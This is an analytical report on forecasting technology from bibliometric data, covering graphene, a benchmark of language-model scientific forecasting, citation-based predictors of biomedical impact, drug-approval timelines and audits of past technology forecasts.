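Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had an even larger boom. Barth and Marx (2008), in *Graphene*, found that papers on the material had multiplied since researchers isolated it in 2004, and thought these papers' impact might grow faster than that of early papers on carbon nanotubes. Geim (2009), in *Graphene*, cited bibliometric forecasts that the literature would keep growing rapidly. It did, and Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Golden Eras of Graphene Science and Technology*, counted 127,546 papers up to 2017.

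Graphene sales did not keep pace with the papers. Nguyen and colleagues cite a projection that the world market would reach 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, by 2020. Researchers who pooled 103 market reports found an average estimate of $380 million for 2022, according to the Graphene Flagship's *Global graphene market will continue to grow, researchers find* (2024). Individual estimates for that year ranged from $50 million to $1.1 billion, partly because some analysts include products that contain graphene. The projection looks far too high, but the size of the error is uncertain.

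I-Connect007 lists tyres, coatings and sports goods among graphene's first practical uses, rather than the transparent phones people had imagined. Slow technical progress doesn't explain graphene's modest sales. *The 2D Materials Roadmap* (2025) reports that large graphene films now cost a hundred-millionth as much per unit area as the microscopic flakes sold in 2007, yet their production has only reached the pilot-line stage.

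### Asking language models

Word2vec gives each word a single vector whatever its context. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) names this as a main limitation of such older methods. Large language models interpret words in context, and a forecaster can ask one what will happen. A fair test has to use results from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

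Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test called CUSP from 4,760 results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The results cover eight fields, with half from biology and AI and 375 from materials science. Those in the natural sciences come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Wu and colleagues turned all the results into 17,429 questions of four kinds, which require a model to predict whether researchers would achieve a result by a given date, choose which of several approaches would work, propose an approach, or name the month a result would appear. Some of the yes-or-no questions use altered versions of real findings, so the correct answer is no.

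These are the scores on results from after each model's cutoff:

| Model | Choosing the approach (chance: 25%) | Whether it will happen (chance: 50%) | Proposing an approach (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
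| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

All six models chose the right approach well above chance. Their average score was highest in environmental science (65%) and lowest in chemistry (48%). But a real forecaster would not know that somebody had solved the problem, or have the right answer in a list of options, as the models did here. When the models had to propose an approach themselves, they often suggested something feasible that differed from what the researchers had done. GPT-5.4 scored highest for matching the real method, with only 3.3 out of 10.

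The models were close to guessing when predicting whether a result would happen, and their average was lower in materials science than in any other field, at 46%. Wu and colleagues point out that always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. That comparison is probably too harsh, because they corrected the models' scores for bias towards yes or no, and the same correction should reduce the score for "always no" to 50%. A bigger problem is that GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% on results from before its cutoff, which its training data could have included. The questions may mostly test whether a model can tell a real finding from a slightly altered one. If a model can't do this for past results, we can learn little from its scores about how hard it is to predict future ones.

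The late dates are also weaker evidence than they look, because CUSP includes only questions about results that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose ten results will arrive one a year over the next decade, and a forecaster who can't tell which will come first predicts year five for all of them. An auditor who checks after one year will see only the first result, whose forecast was four years late, even though the ten forecasts are about right on average. Wu and colleagues also found that always guessing the average date of the later results would have beaten every model, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

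One forecast avoids this selection of results because it was made in advance. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when the best score would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This fairer test found the same error, but it covered only one question.

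Humans predicted 100 results from AI research better than GPT-4o did when both had the same background evidence. They were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions, against 52.5% for the model, and chose the right approach 67% of the time, against 40%. But they answered after the results had come out, with instructions to skip any they recognised, so vague memories of the news may have helped some of them. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. In the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 26 percentage points higher than GPT-4o at choosing the approach, so humans may no longer lead there. GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a result would happen.

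## Predicting which biomedical research will become treatments, and when

Auditors can test forecasts more strictly in medicine than in materials science, because clinical trials and drug approvals leave dated public records. Instead of counting later papers on the same subject, an auditor can check whether a promising paper led to a treatment.

### How often promising research pays off

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading basic-science journals. They found 101 papers with a clear promise of a new way to treat or prevent disease, and checked what had come of each one by October 2002.

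| Stage reached by October 2002 | Papers (of 101) |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 |
| In extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

A forecaster who knew nothing else about such a paper should therefore have given it about a 5% chance of leading to a licensed treatment within about 20 years. With only five successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The rate for ordinary papers is presumably much lower, since most promise no treatment.

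Two facts would have improved the forecast. The first is that promising findings reached human trials about eight times as fast when an author worked in industry, although the uncertainty is large (3 to 19 times). Companies may join projects that are already close to a product, so this doesn't show that recruiting a company speeds up research. The second is that if nobody had published a human study within 10 to 12 years, one was unlikely to appear later.

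In a 2008 study, *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions*, the same group started with successful interventions and traced their histories back. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, it covered 32 interventions. Each had at least one article from 1990 to 2004 that claimed it was effective and received 1,000 or more citations. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes the main result, a median of 24 years between the first description of a substance and its first highly cited article. The middle half of the lags ranged from 14 to 44 years.

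That median includes interventions that later studies contradicted or found to be weaker than first claimed. These interventions had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest, and many were old substances, such as vitamin E and oestrogens, that had been available for decades before non-randomised studies reported implausibly large benefits.

Even 17 years is a poor forecast for a new discovery, because the sample contains only interventions that had become famous by 2004. A substance first described in 1985 could appear in it only if its lag was 19 years or less. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* also reports that its citation threshold excluded bone marrow transplantation, antibodies for cancer and all gene tests, and may have favoured common diseases.

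The measured lag also depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. A review of such studies, *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, lists one estimate of three years from patent to new drug and another of 306 years from the first relevant publication to the electrocardiogram.

### An early warning from citation networks

If only one promising paper in 20 leads to a licensed treatment, a method that identified those papers early would be very valuable. The best-known attempt is DELPHI (Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact), which Weis and Jacobson built at MIT from papers published in 42 journals between 1980 and 2019. They described it in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (2021).

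DELPHI doesn't read the papers. It uses a network that links papers, authors, institutions and journals, and measures how each paper's place in that network changes over time. Jiang, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of medical technologies may be predicted using constructed graph bibliometrics*, rebuilt the system for medical journals and list its 28 inputs. They fall into three groups:

- The paper's own record, including its citations in the current year, how many different authors cited it, and its position in the citation network.
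- The authors' records, including their total papers and citations, their recent co-authors, and their h-index (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each).
- The records of the journals the authors have published in, such as average citations per paper.

Many of the inputs are two-year changes, so a rising author looks different from an established one with the same totals.

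DELPHI is trained to predict which papers will be in the top 5% by importance in the citation network five years after publication. It measures importance with a version of PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that gives more weight to links from important pages. To avoid favouring older papers, it scores each paper by how many standard deviations its PageRank is above or below the mean for papers published around the same time.

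In a blinded retrospective test, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. According to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*, it sometimes did so within a year of publication. It also found more than twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would miss.

Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications* quotes Daniel Koch of King's College London, who complained that DELPHI optimises "scientific self-reference" because it defines impact mostly by citations. Anders Sandberg of Oxford cited the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Other critics feared that DELPHI would perpetuate academic biases, including those about gender and background.

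Weis and Jacobson replied in MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* that users can substitute their own definition of impact, that many inputs should be harder to manipulate than a citation count, and that experts should always check the results. They also argued that DELPHI can reduce bias by finding good papers in lower-ranked journals. But they acknowledged that until a paper has citations, the only available inputs concern reputation, such as its authors and journal. The critics' objection therefore applies most strongly to the earliest warnings.

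Weis and Jacobson's own example, Alzheimer's disease, shows why it matters what a forecasting system is trained to predict. For about 20 years, most of the field's money went to the theory that a protein called amyloid causes the disease, and they wrote that this had produced no effective medicines. A system trained on citations would probably have favoured amyloid papers throughout. They propose grouping research into clusters that have little to do with one another and funding several of them. US regulators have since approved two amyloid-clearing drugs that modestly slow the disease, so abandoning the theory completely would also have been a mistake.

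Weis and Jacobson also made an advance forecast. They trained DELPHI on data up to 2017 and listed about 50 papers from 2018 that the model predicted would have high impact by 2023. Anyone with the citation data could now score the list, but the test would be fairly easy. By 2019 every listed paper had at least 24 citations and about two-thirds had 100 or more, so simply picking the most-cited papers might do well too.

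The list also shows how much DELPHI's target differs from whether research becomes a treatment. It includes a study of causes of death worldwide and a comparison of health spending in rich countries, which people were likely to cite but which could never become treatments. Another paper described engineered bacteria for phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disease. That paper could still count as a correct prediction for DELPHI, even though Synlogic, the company developing the bacteria, stopped a late-stage trial of an improved strain in 2024 because the trial looked unlikely to succeed.

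### What rare successes do to a good detector

The test of DELPHI measured its recall, the share of breakthroughs that it caught. Horizons understandably misread the result, reporting that DELPHI had correctly determined "in 19 out of 20 cases" whether a paper would reach the top 5%. Someone deciding what to fund also needs to know DELPHI's precision, the share of flagged papers that turn out to be breakthroughs.

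Suppose a detector catches 95% of breakthroughs and wrongly flags only 5% of other papers. Among 10,000 papers that include 10 breakthroughs, it would flag nine or ten of the breakthroughs and about 500 of the rest. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. In general,

precision = R × B / (R × B + F × (1 − B)),

where R is recall, F is the share of other papers that the detector wrongly flags, and B is the base rate, or the share of all papers that are breakthroughs. The same detector gives very different results as the base rate changes:

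| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% (about the share licensed in the 2003 study) | 50% |
| 1% (about the share in extensive use) | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

DELPHI's training data contained almost 1.7 million papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Artificial intelligence tool predicts ‘seminal’ research* (2021). The top 5% would be about 85,000 papers. The experts' 20 technologies are surely not the only important ones. If 1,000 papers were as important as those, and DELPHI flagged 85,000 papers including 950 of the 1,000, about 1% of the papers it flagged would be breakthroughs.

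DELPHI does much better on its own target, high future standing in the citation network, which is less rare. Times Higher Education reports that about 40% of the papers chosen by citation counts two years after publication are false positives, and that DELPHI halves that share. These figures don't measure how well DELPHI predicts treatments.

Jiang and colleagues tested their version for medical journals on a set in which half the papers were high-impact, which made its flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. By definition, only 5% of papers are high-impact. Using data from the year of publication to predict impact five years later, the model caught 98% of the high-impact papers and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. In that test set, 94% of the papers it flagged were high-impact. At the real base rate of 5%, the same error rates would reduce that to 44%.

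Even the 98% is probably too high. Jiang and colleagues balanced the two groups by creating artificial high-impact papers that blended the data of real ones, before splitting the data into training and test sets. The test set therefore contained papers very similar to ones the model was trained on, which is a form of leakage.

DELPHI's reported balanced accuracy is 0.77 with one year of data and 0.87 with two. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so it doesn't show whether precision is low. At a base rate of 5%, a balanced accuracy of 0.77 could mean a precision of 15% or 74%, depending on whether the errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

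Whether low precision matters depends on how much time and money each false alarm wastes. Reading 500 abstracts to find nine of ten breakthroughs is far better than reading 10,000, but nobody could afford to run 500 clinical trials to find them.

### Predicting a citation in a clinical trial

Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) predicted an outcome closer to patient care in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*. Their program, built at the US National Institutes of Health, predicts whether a clinical trial or guideline will ever cite a given paper.

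The program has 22 inputs. One is the paper's citation rate. Six describe its subject (human, animal, molecular or cellular, disease, drug, and treatment or diagnosis), using index terms that specialists at the National Library of Medicine assign. The other 15 summarise the subjects of the papers that cite it. Hutchins and colleagues trained the program on 100,000 papers and tested it on another 100,000, using only information available two years after publication.

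The program was right about 84% of the papers, which Hutchins and colleagues compare with 19% by chance. The 19% appears to be the share of papers in the test that clinical articles later cited. If so, a program that always predicted that a paper would not be cited would have been right 81% of the time, only 3 percentage points less.

Their other score gives a better idea of what the program adds. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

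F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The program's F1 was 0.56. If its precision and recall were equal, and 190 of 1,000 papers would get a clinical citation, it would flag 190 papers, 106 of them correctly. Flagging every paper would give an F1 of only 0.32, so the program's predictions were useful.

Most of the information came from the citing papers. F1 rose to 0.68 with the full citation record, but fell to 0.36 when the program used only a paper's own subject. Hutchins and colleagues swapped some real citations for artificial ones to see what changed the scores. Citations from papers about human disease, drugs and treatment raised the scores most, while citations from purely molecular research lowered them slightly. The program seems to work largely by detecting that other researchers have started moving an idea towards the clinic, which is useful, but the signal comes late for basic research.

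A clinical citation is weak evidence that a paper will lead to a treatment. The average clinical article cites 25 papers, and it may cite one only for background or for a method. Within 20 years, clinical articles had cited about a quarter of all papers published in 1995. Most trials don't lead to an approved treatment either. Of the 27 promising findings that reached a randomised trial in the 2003 study, only five led to a licensed treatment, so a perfect forecast of which findings would reach a trial would have been wrong in 22 cases if used to predict licensing.

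Hutchins and colleagues checked whether their scores also predicted how trials turned out. Trials that cited the highest-scoring papers were only about 5% more likely to report a positive result or advance to the next phase than trials that cited the lowest-scoring ones. The difference was statistically significant because the analysis included so many papers, but it would be little help in choosing a drug.

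The program can correctly predict that no clinical article will cite a paper and still miss a major discovery. Four papers from 1984 on the genetics of the body clock led to the 2017 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. All four had the program's lowest score, and no clinical article cited any of them in the next 33 years. This case was unusual, because the papers behind every other Nobel Prize in that field from 1995 to 2018 had at least one clinical citation.

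The program was 81% accurate, compared with 69% for experts who had read the papers. But the experts had rated each paper's chance of substantially improving human health, so the comparison counts them as wrong whenever a paper with a real chance of helping patients had no clinical citation. Hutchins and colleagues advise caution about the comparison.

A paper's text may be more useful for forecasting than its citation count. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* used 43.3 million papers from 1990 to 2019 to predict which ones would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. Citations predicted this only moderately well, while models that used titles, abstracts and other data achieved an AUC above 0.9. This means that a randomly chosen paper that appeared in such documents would get a higher score than a randomly chosen paper that didn't more than 90% of the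 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The task looks harder within a single speciality. In *What predicts citation counts and translational impact in headache research?*, the best model for guidelines and policy documents reached an AUC of only 0.71. The higher figure may come partly from distinguishing clinical fields from basic ones, which is much easier than choosing between two headache papers. An AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged papers would be false alarms.

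### Dating a drug from papers on its target

None of these systems predicts when a treatment will arrive. Fred Ledley's group at Bentley University studies timing by fitting growth curves to publications on a drug's target, usually the protein it acts on. In *Timelines of translational science* (2017), McNamee, Walsh and Ledley applied the method to 138 drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2014.

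They fitted a logistic curve to the logarithm of the running total of papers:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))).

N is the number of papers so far, and L, r and t0 are again the ceiling, the speed of growth and the midpoint. The "initiation" point, when growth accelerates most, comes 1.32 ÷ r years before the midpoint, and the "established" point, when growth slows most sharply, comes 1.32 ÷ r years after it. With a midpoint of 1990 and an r of 0.1, the two points fall in 1977 and 2003.

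Research on a target counts as "established" while most of the papers are still to come. For a target with a ceiling of 10,000 papers, the formula puts the initiation point at about seven papers and the established point at about 1,430.

The curve fitted the targets of 102 of the drugs. Another 17 had no clearly known target, and the targets of the remaining 19 didn't follow the curve. The median initiation point was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 29 to the first clinical trial and 36 to approval. Regulators approved none of the 102 drugs before its target was established. The 29 drugs that entered trials before that point took an average of 11.5 years to be approved, while the 73 that entered later took an average of 8.5.

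McNamee and colleagues conclude that drug development is more efficient once a target is mature, and value the three-year difference at $100 million to $200 million per drug. But some difference would appear even if maturity had no effect. Suppose regulators approve two drugs in 2012, both for targets established in 2002. If one took eight years and the other took twelve, the faster drug entered trials in 2004, after its target was established, and the slower one entered in 2000, before its target was established. Slow drugs are more likely to have started before any given date, so they tend to fall in the "early" group.

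McNamee and colleagues expected maturity to make no difference for drugs that researchers found by their effects on cells or animals, often without knowing the target. But the gap for these drugs was 3.5 years, in the same direction as for the others and slightly larger. With only 15 such drugs, the gap wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that maturity matters for them.

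The absence of early approvals is also less striking than it sounds, because the median target was established around 2000, at least ten years before any approval in the sample, and the sample includes only drugs that succeeded. To show that maturity improves a drug's odds of success, researchers would have to compare these targets with those of drugs that failed. McNamee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many failures came from immature targets.

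The group does cite its earlier work that included failures. Early programmes for monoclonal antibodies, gene therapies and drugs made from nucleotides all failed, and successful products entered trials only as each technology approached its established point. This evidence supports the idea better than the approved drugs do, but it covers only three broad technologies, whose histories the group already knew. Waiting for the established point would also have delayed the 29 successful drugs that entered trials before it.

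Like other logistic fits, the model is hard to use for forecasting dates because early data can't determine the ceiling, so nobody can reliably calculate the established point until growth has slowed. Even then, the wait for a drug varies. Four of the 102 drugs won approval within five years of the established point. McNamee and Ledley (2017) found in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* that the first approval of a cancer drug came an average of 14 years after that point. McNamee and colleagues say they have not tested whether their model can predict anything in advance.

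Starting from the initiation point would give a longer warning but a less reliable date. For the protein that is defective in cystic fibrosis, the model puts initiation at 1976. Adding the median of 36 years gives 2012, the year regulators approved ivacaftor, but nobody had identified the protein in 1976, so no analyst could have counted papers about it then. For hepatitis C, initiation was in 1986, and the same calculation gives 2022, nine years after the 2013 approval of sofosbuvir, which cures most patients.

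## Forecasts of dated events, and how errors in a trend become errors in a date

Many technology forecasts predict that something will happen by a particular year, such as satellite broadcasts to homes by 2000 or robotic scouts on the battlefield by 2020. Auditors have scored large sets of these predictions across many technologies. These forecasts came mostly from experts, scenarios and trends, so the audits provide very little evidence about forecasts based on papers and patents, but they give some idea of which events forecasters could place in time, and how accurately.

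### What counted as a success

Fye and colleagues scored about 300 technology forecasts in a project for the US Defense Department. The team's own analysts looked up whether and when each event had happened. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), a forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time it looked ahead. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, so an event that came too early also counted as a failure.

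The team left out forecasts that were too vague to check. To interpret the rest, it later wrote a dictionary, which *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) reproduces. "Soon" means one to five years, "several" means four to ten, and "significant" growth is more than 15%. A statement that something "may" happen doesn't count as a forecast, and "likely" counts as "will".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* as very likely by the end of the century. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. Albright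 kept the vague forecasts, such as one predicting new techniques for keeping fit, and the judges disagreed most about those. Because the ratings were averaged, an innovation that four judges rated 1 and the other four rated 3 ("not yet") would count as accurate even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened.

Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions, nearly all for 2020, from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. They dropped vague predictions and removed caveats from others, so "X is possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions in their own fields and could give partial credit. A prediction counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had a fully tested system, had one for sale, or was using one, even experimentally.

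| Audit | Forecasts | Judges | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The team's analysts | Date error within 30% of the time ahead | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100 | Eight experts | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Ten Army scientists | A working system anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

Kott and Perconti point out that their score of 76% is far higher than the 14% for Fye's long-range forecasts. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests, since under theirs a prediction never loses marks for coming true early, and even gets credit if the thing it predicted already existed. One of the 81 predictions, from a book published in 2000, was that mortar rounds would be precision-guided, but the Swedish army already had guided mortar rounds by the mid-1990s. When Kott and Perconti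 counted any prediction that pointed to a promising direction for research, the score rose to 89%. They were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in long-range forecasts being useful.

Neither the 1967 list nor the five military works were bibliometric. It is harder to tell whether Fye's sample included any bibliometric forecasts, but Mullins's follow-up has no method category for them. Forecasts made from patent counts would presumably have been grouped with other trend forecasts under "quantitative trend analysis", so nobody can score them separately.

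### Which methods got the date right

Fye and colleagues tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists them as the method, time horizon, field, type of prediction, the technology's maturity and complexity, where the forecast came from, the region it covered, and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

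It would be convenient if this were true, because a forecaster could ask experts what is coming and use trends to date it. But the follow-up, which Open Philanthropy commissioned from the same team, found something different. It covered forecasts for ten or more years ahead, including some about population, the economy and natural resources. These are the results for the five methods with more than ten forecasts each:

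| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Date within 30% | Average date error, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Experts | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

This time the experts came last on both questions. This is weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all of their forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. All the qualitative trends came from one NASA report. The quantitative trends came from three documents with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%, so the choice of document mattered about as much as the choice of method.

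There is better evidence that quantitative trends predict timing more accurately than expert opinion does. A 2012 extension of Fye's project, which started with 300 documents and verified 1,055 forecasts, also found this advantage, according to New Space Economy. Attempts to build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate failed in both the extension and the follow-up.

The RAND experts also seem to have been pessimistic, since the events they got right happened about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Vague wording explains part of this. They predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a light, rocket-type weapon that one person could carry, but the bazooka had fit that description since 1942. When an event seems to have happened before the forecast was made, the auditor has probably misunderstood the forecast.

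The experts' forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, while random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. With 58 forecasts, the experts' record can't be distinguished from guessing. Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method beat guessing, because Mullins tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing and treated those that weren't as better. Muehlhauser also didn't find the random-guess baseline convincing for either study.

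The follow-up also complicates the finding about time horizons, since its success rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. Fye's 14% came from the same team using the same 30% rule, so long-range success rates evidently depend heavily on which forecasts the auditors pick. The rule also allows larger errors in longer forecasts, three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a 30-year one, so the success rate can stay steady even as errors grow.

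### From an error in the trend to an error in the date

If performance grows at an improvement rate of k, the wait for an event that requires an F-fold gain is

T = ln(F) / k.

For a 100-fold gain, ln(F) is about 4.6, so the wait is 4.6 years at k = 1.0 and 46 years at k = 0.1. This is how two mistakes would change those dates:

| | k = 1.0 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a 100-fold gain | 4.6 years | 46 years |
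| The rate is really 20% lower | 5.8 years | 58 years |
| The event really needs a 200-fold gain | 5.3 years | 53 years |

An error in the annual growth rate, k, multiplies the whole wait. If the true rate is 0.8 times the assumed one, the wait is 1.25 times as long, whatever the technology. Misjudging the required level or the current level by a factor of f moves the date by ln(f) / k years, however large the total gain. For a factor of two, that is one doubling time, which is 0.7 years at k = 1.0 and 6.9 years at k = 0.1.

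The errors in the patent-based rates look more serious when converted into dates. At the measured rate of 9.5% a year, solar panels take 24 years to deliver ten times as many watts per dollar. At the rate of 16.1% estimated from patent centrality, they would take 14. For genome sequencing, the estimated rate is too low, which gives a wait of nearly 19 years instead of about eight.

A similar conversion works for quantities that grow by a roughly constant amount each year. A 1972 forecast in Mullins's data was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was only 3% too high. But the level was rising by about two parts per million a year, so it didn't reach 380 until around 2005.

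Uncertainty about the rate also produces a lopsided range of dates. Suppose k is estimated at 0.1 but could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. A 100-fold gain could then take between 31 and 92 years, with a central estimate of 46, so the range extends three times as far above the central estimate as below it. If k might be zero, the gain might never happen.

Fye and Mullins both found that forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late, but an auditor can calculate a date error only for an event that has happened. In Mullins's analysis, 187 of the 423 forecasts had no date of occurrence. Many of the longest delays are probably among them, so the forecast dates as a whole may have been considerably too optimistic.

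### Computing's better record

All three audits found that forecasts about computing or information did better than the rest. In Albright's audit, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's, predictions about sensing, command systems and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and that nothing else in their data explained the difference.

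The individual comparisons have weaknesses. Albright divided 100 forecasts among nine fields, an average of 11 each. Some of the military forecasters contradicted one another about lasers and electromagnetic guns, and the 43 physical predictions include both sides, so at least two of them had to be wrong. Removing those four predictions would hardly change the result, since the rest would average about 0.67 if one in each pair was right. The pattern is probably real, because three sets of judges found it in different forecasts.

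Albright attributes the accuracy of long-range computing forecasts to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already under way in 1967. A more specific reason may be that when a technology improves quickly, even a large error in the capability an application needs shifts its date by only a few years, although none of the audits tested this. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 90,000-fold in 33 years, while a technology with a k of 0.05 improves only fivefold. Someone in 1967 who underestimated the computing power needed for an application by a factor of 100 would have forecast it about 13 years too early, and it could still have arrived before 2000. In the slower technology, underestimating the requirement by a factor of two would have made the forecast about 14 years too early.

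This reasoning covers only errors in the required level. Overestimating the rate of improvement by 20% makes the predicted time to an event too short by the same proportion in every field, and Fye's test measured errors as a share of the forecast horizon. Fast-improving technologies also tend to have more erratic trends, as the cost records showed, which partly offsets their advantage.

Another possible explanation is that the computing forecasts were easier. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the four best-rated items on the 1967 list, and many large companies were already using computers by then. Kott and Perconti suspect that the maturity of the technologies played a part. A direct test would compare the success of each forecast with the improvement rate of its technology, but Fye's nine attributes did not include that rate.

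Even when progress is fast, a forecast date can also be far off if nobody knows what level of performance the event requires. The 1964 RAND report predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. If its experts had underestimated the computing power needed by a factor of a million, their date would have been 40 years too early, even with computing power doubling every two years.

### Why events are harder to date than thresholds

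The easiest events to date are thresholds on a quantity people already measure, such as batteries reaching $100 per kilowatt-hour. The starting point, the target and the trend are in the same units, so the main uncertainty is whether the trend will continue. Even for these forecasts, researchers seldom publish proper tests. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolated a technology's performance and checked the forecast against data held back from the fitting. Of 5,498 search results, 25 qualified.

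To predict when electric cars will replace petrol cars, a forecaster must judge how cheap batteries need to be, as well as how fast their price will fall, and buyers may disagree with that judgement. In the 1960s, people expected automated grocery and department stores. The technology eventually came, but most shops still have staff. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so.

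Regulation and politics add delays that don't appear in any performance trend, such as the years of trials a new drug needs before approval. Kott and Perconti asked whether a weapon worked, not whether armies had adopted it, because armies often wait for a war before they buy. Decisions by companies are hard to date too. State of AI Report's *Predictions* covers takeovers and spending as well as benchmark results, and 33 of its 69 forecasts about AI were fully right.

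Some evidence suggests that people can predict when a technology will be adopted. Kott and Perconti cite a review of TechCast, a long-running expert forecasting project that predicts when 30% of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. For forecasts made ten years ahead, the review reported typical errors ranging from one year in one direction to three years in the other. That would be an excellent record, but the project seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%, which leaves a lot of room for generous scoring.

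Events that need several technologies tend to come later than a forecaster would guess from looking at each one separately. Suppose a delivery robot needs better batteries, better grippers and better vision, and each has an even chance of being good enough within ten years. If the three are independent, the chance that all will be ready by then is one in eight. If the date when each becomes good enough follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, the chance that all three are ready doesn't reach one half until about year 13. The delay is smaller if the technologies depend on the same underlying advance, because they then tend to arrive together.

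## Papers and patents as indicators of progress in AI

AI looks like a good subject for bibliometric forecasting because its researchers publish so much. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni et al., 2022) found that the number of AI papers posted to arXiv each month was doubling about every 23 months. Several teams have tried to forecast the field from patents, papers or citations, and enough time has passed to check some of their results.

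### Techniques and applications ranked by patent centrality

*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) estimated improvement rates for different kinds of AI. Magee's group at MIT had developed the method, so the paper was not an independent test of it.

The team found 19,978 AI patents among those the US had granted up to September 2020. Many patents mention an AI technique as background without using it, so the team looked for keywords only in the abstracts and in the claims, which define what a patent protects. They sorted the patents into techniques, such as decision trees, and applications, such as speech recognition. For each group they calculated the average patent centrality, which depends on how many citation paths run through the patents that the group cites, and converted it into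 an improvement rate, k. These are some of the results:

| Technique | Estimated k | Application | Estimated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 | Natural language generation | 1.96 |
| Multi-task learning | 0.86 | Predictive analytics | 1.38 |
| Cognitive modelling | 0.73 | Dialogue | 1.20 |
| Logic programming | 0.73 | Sentiment analysis | 1.15 |
| Meta-learning | 0.69 | Speech processing | 0.72 |
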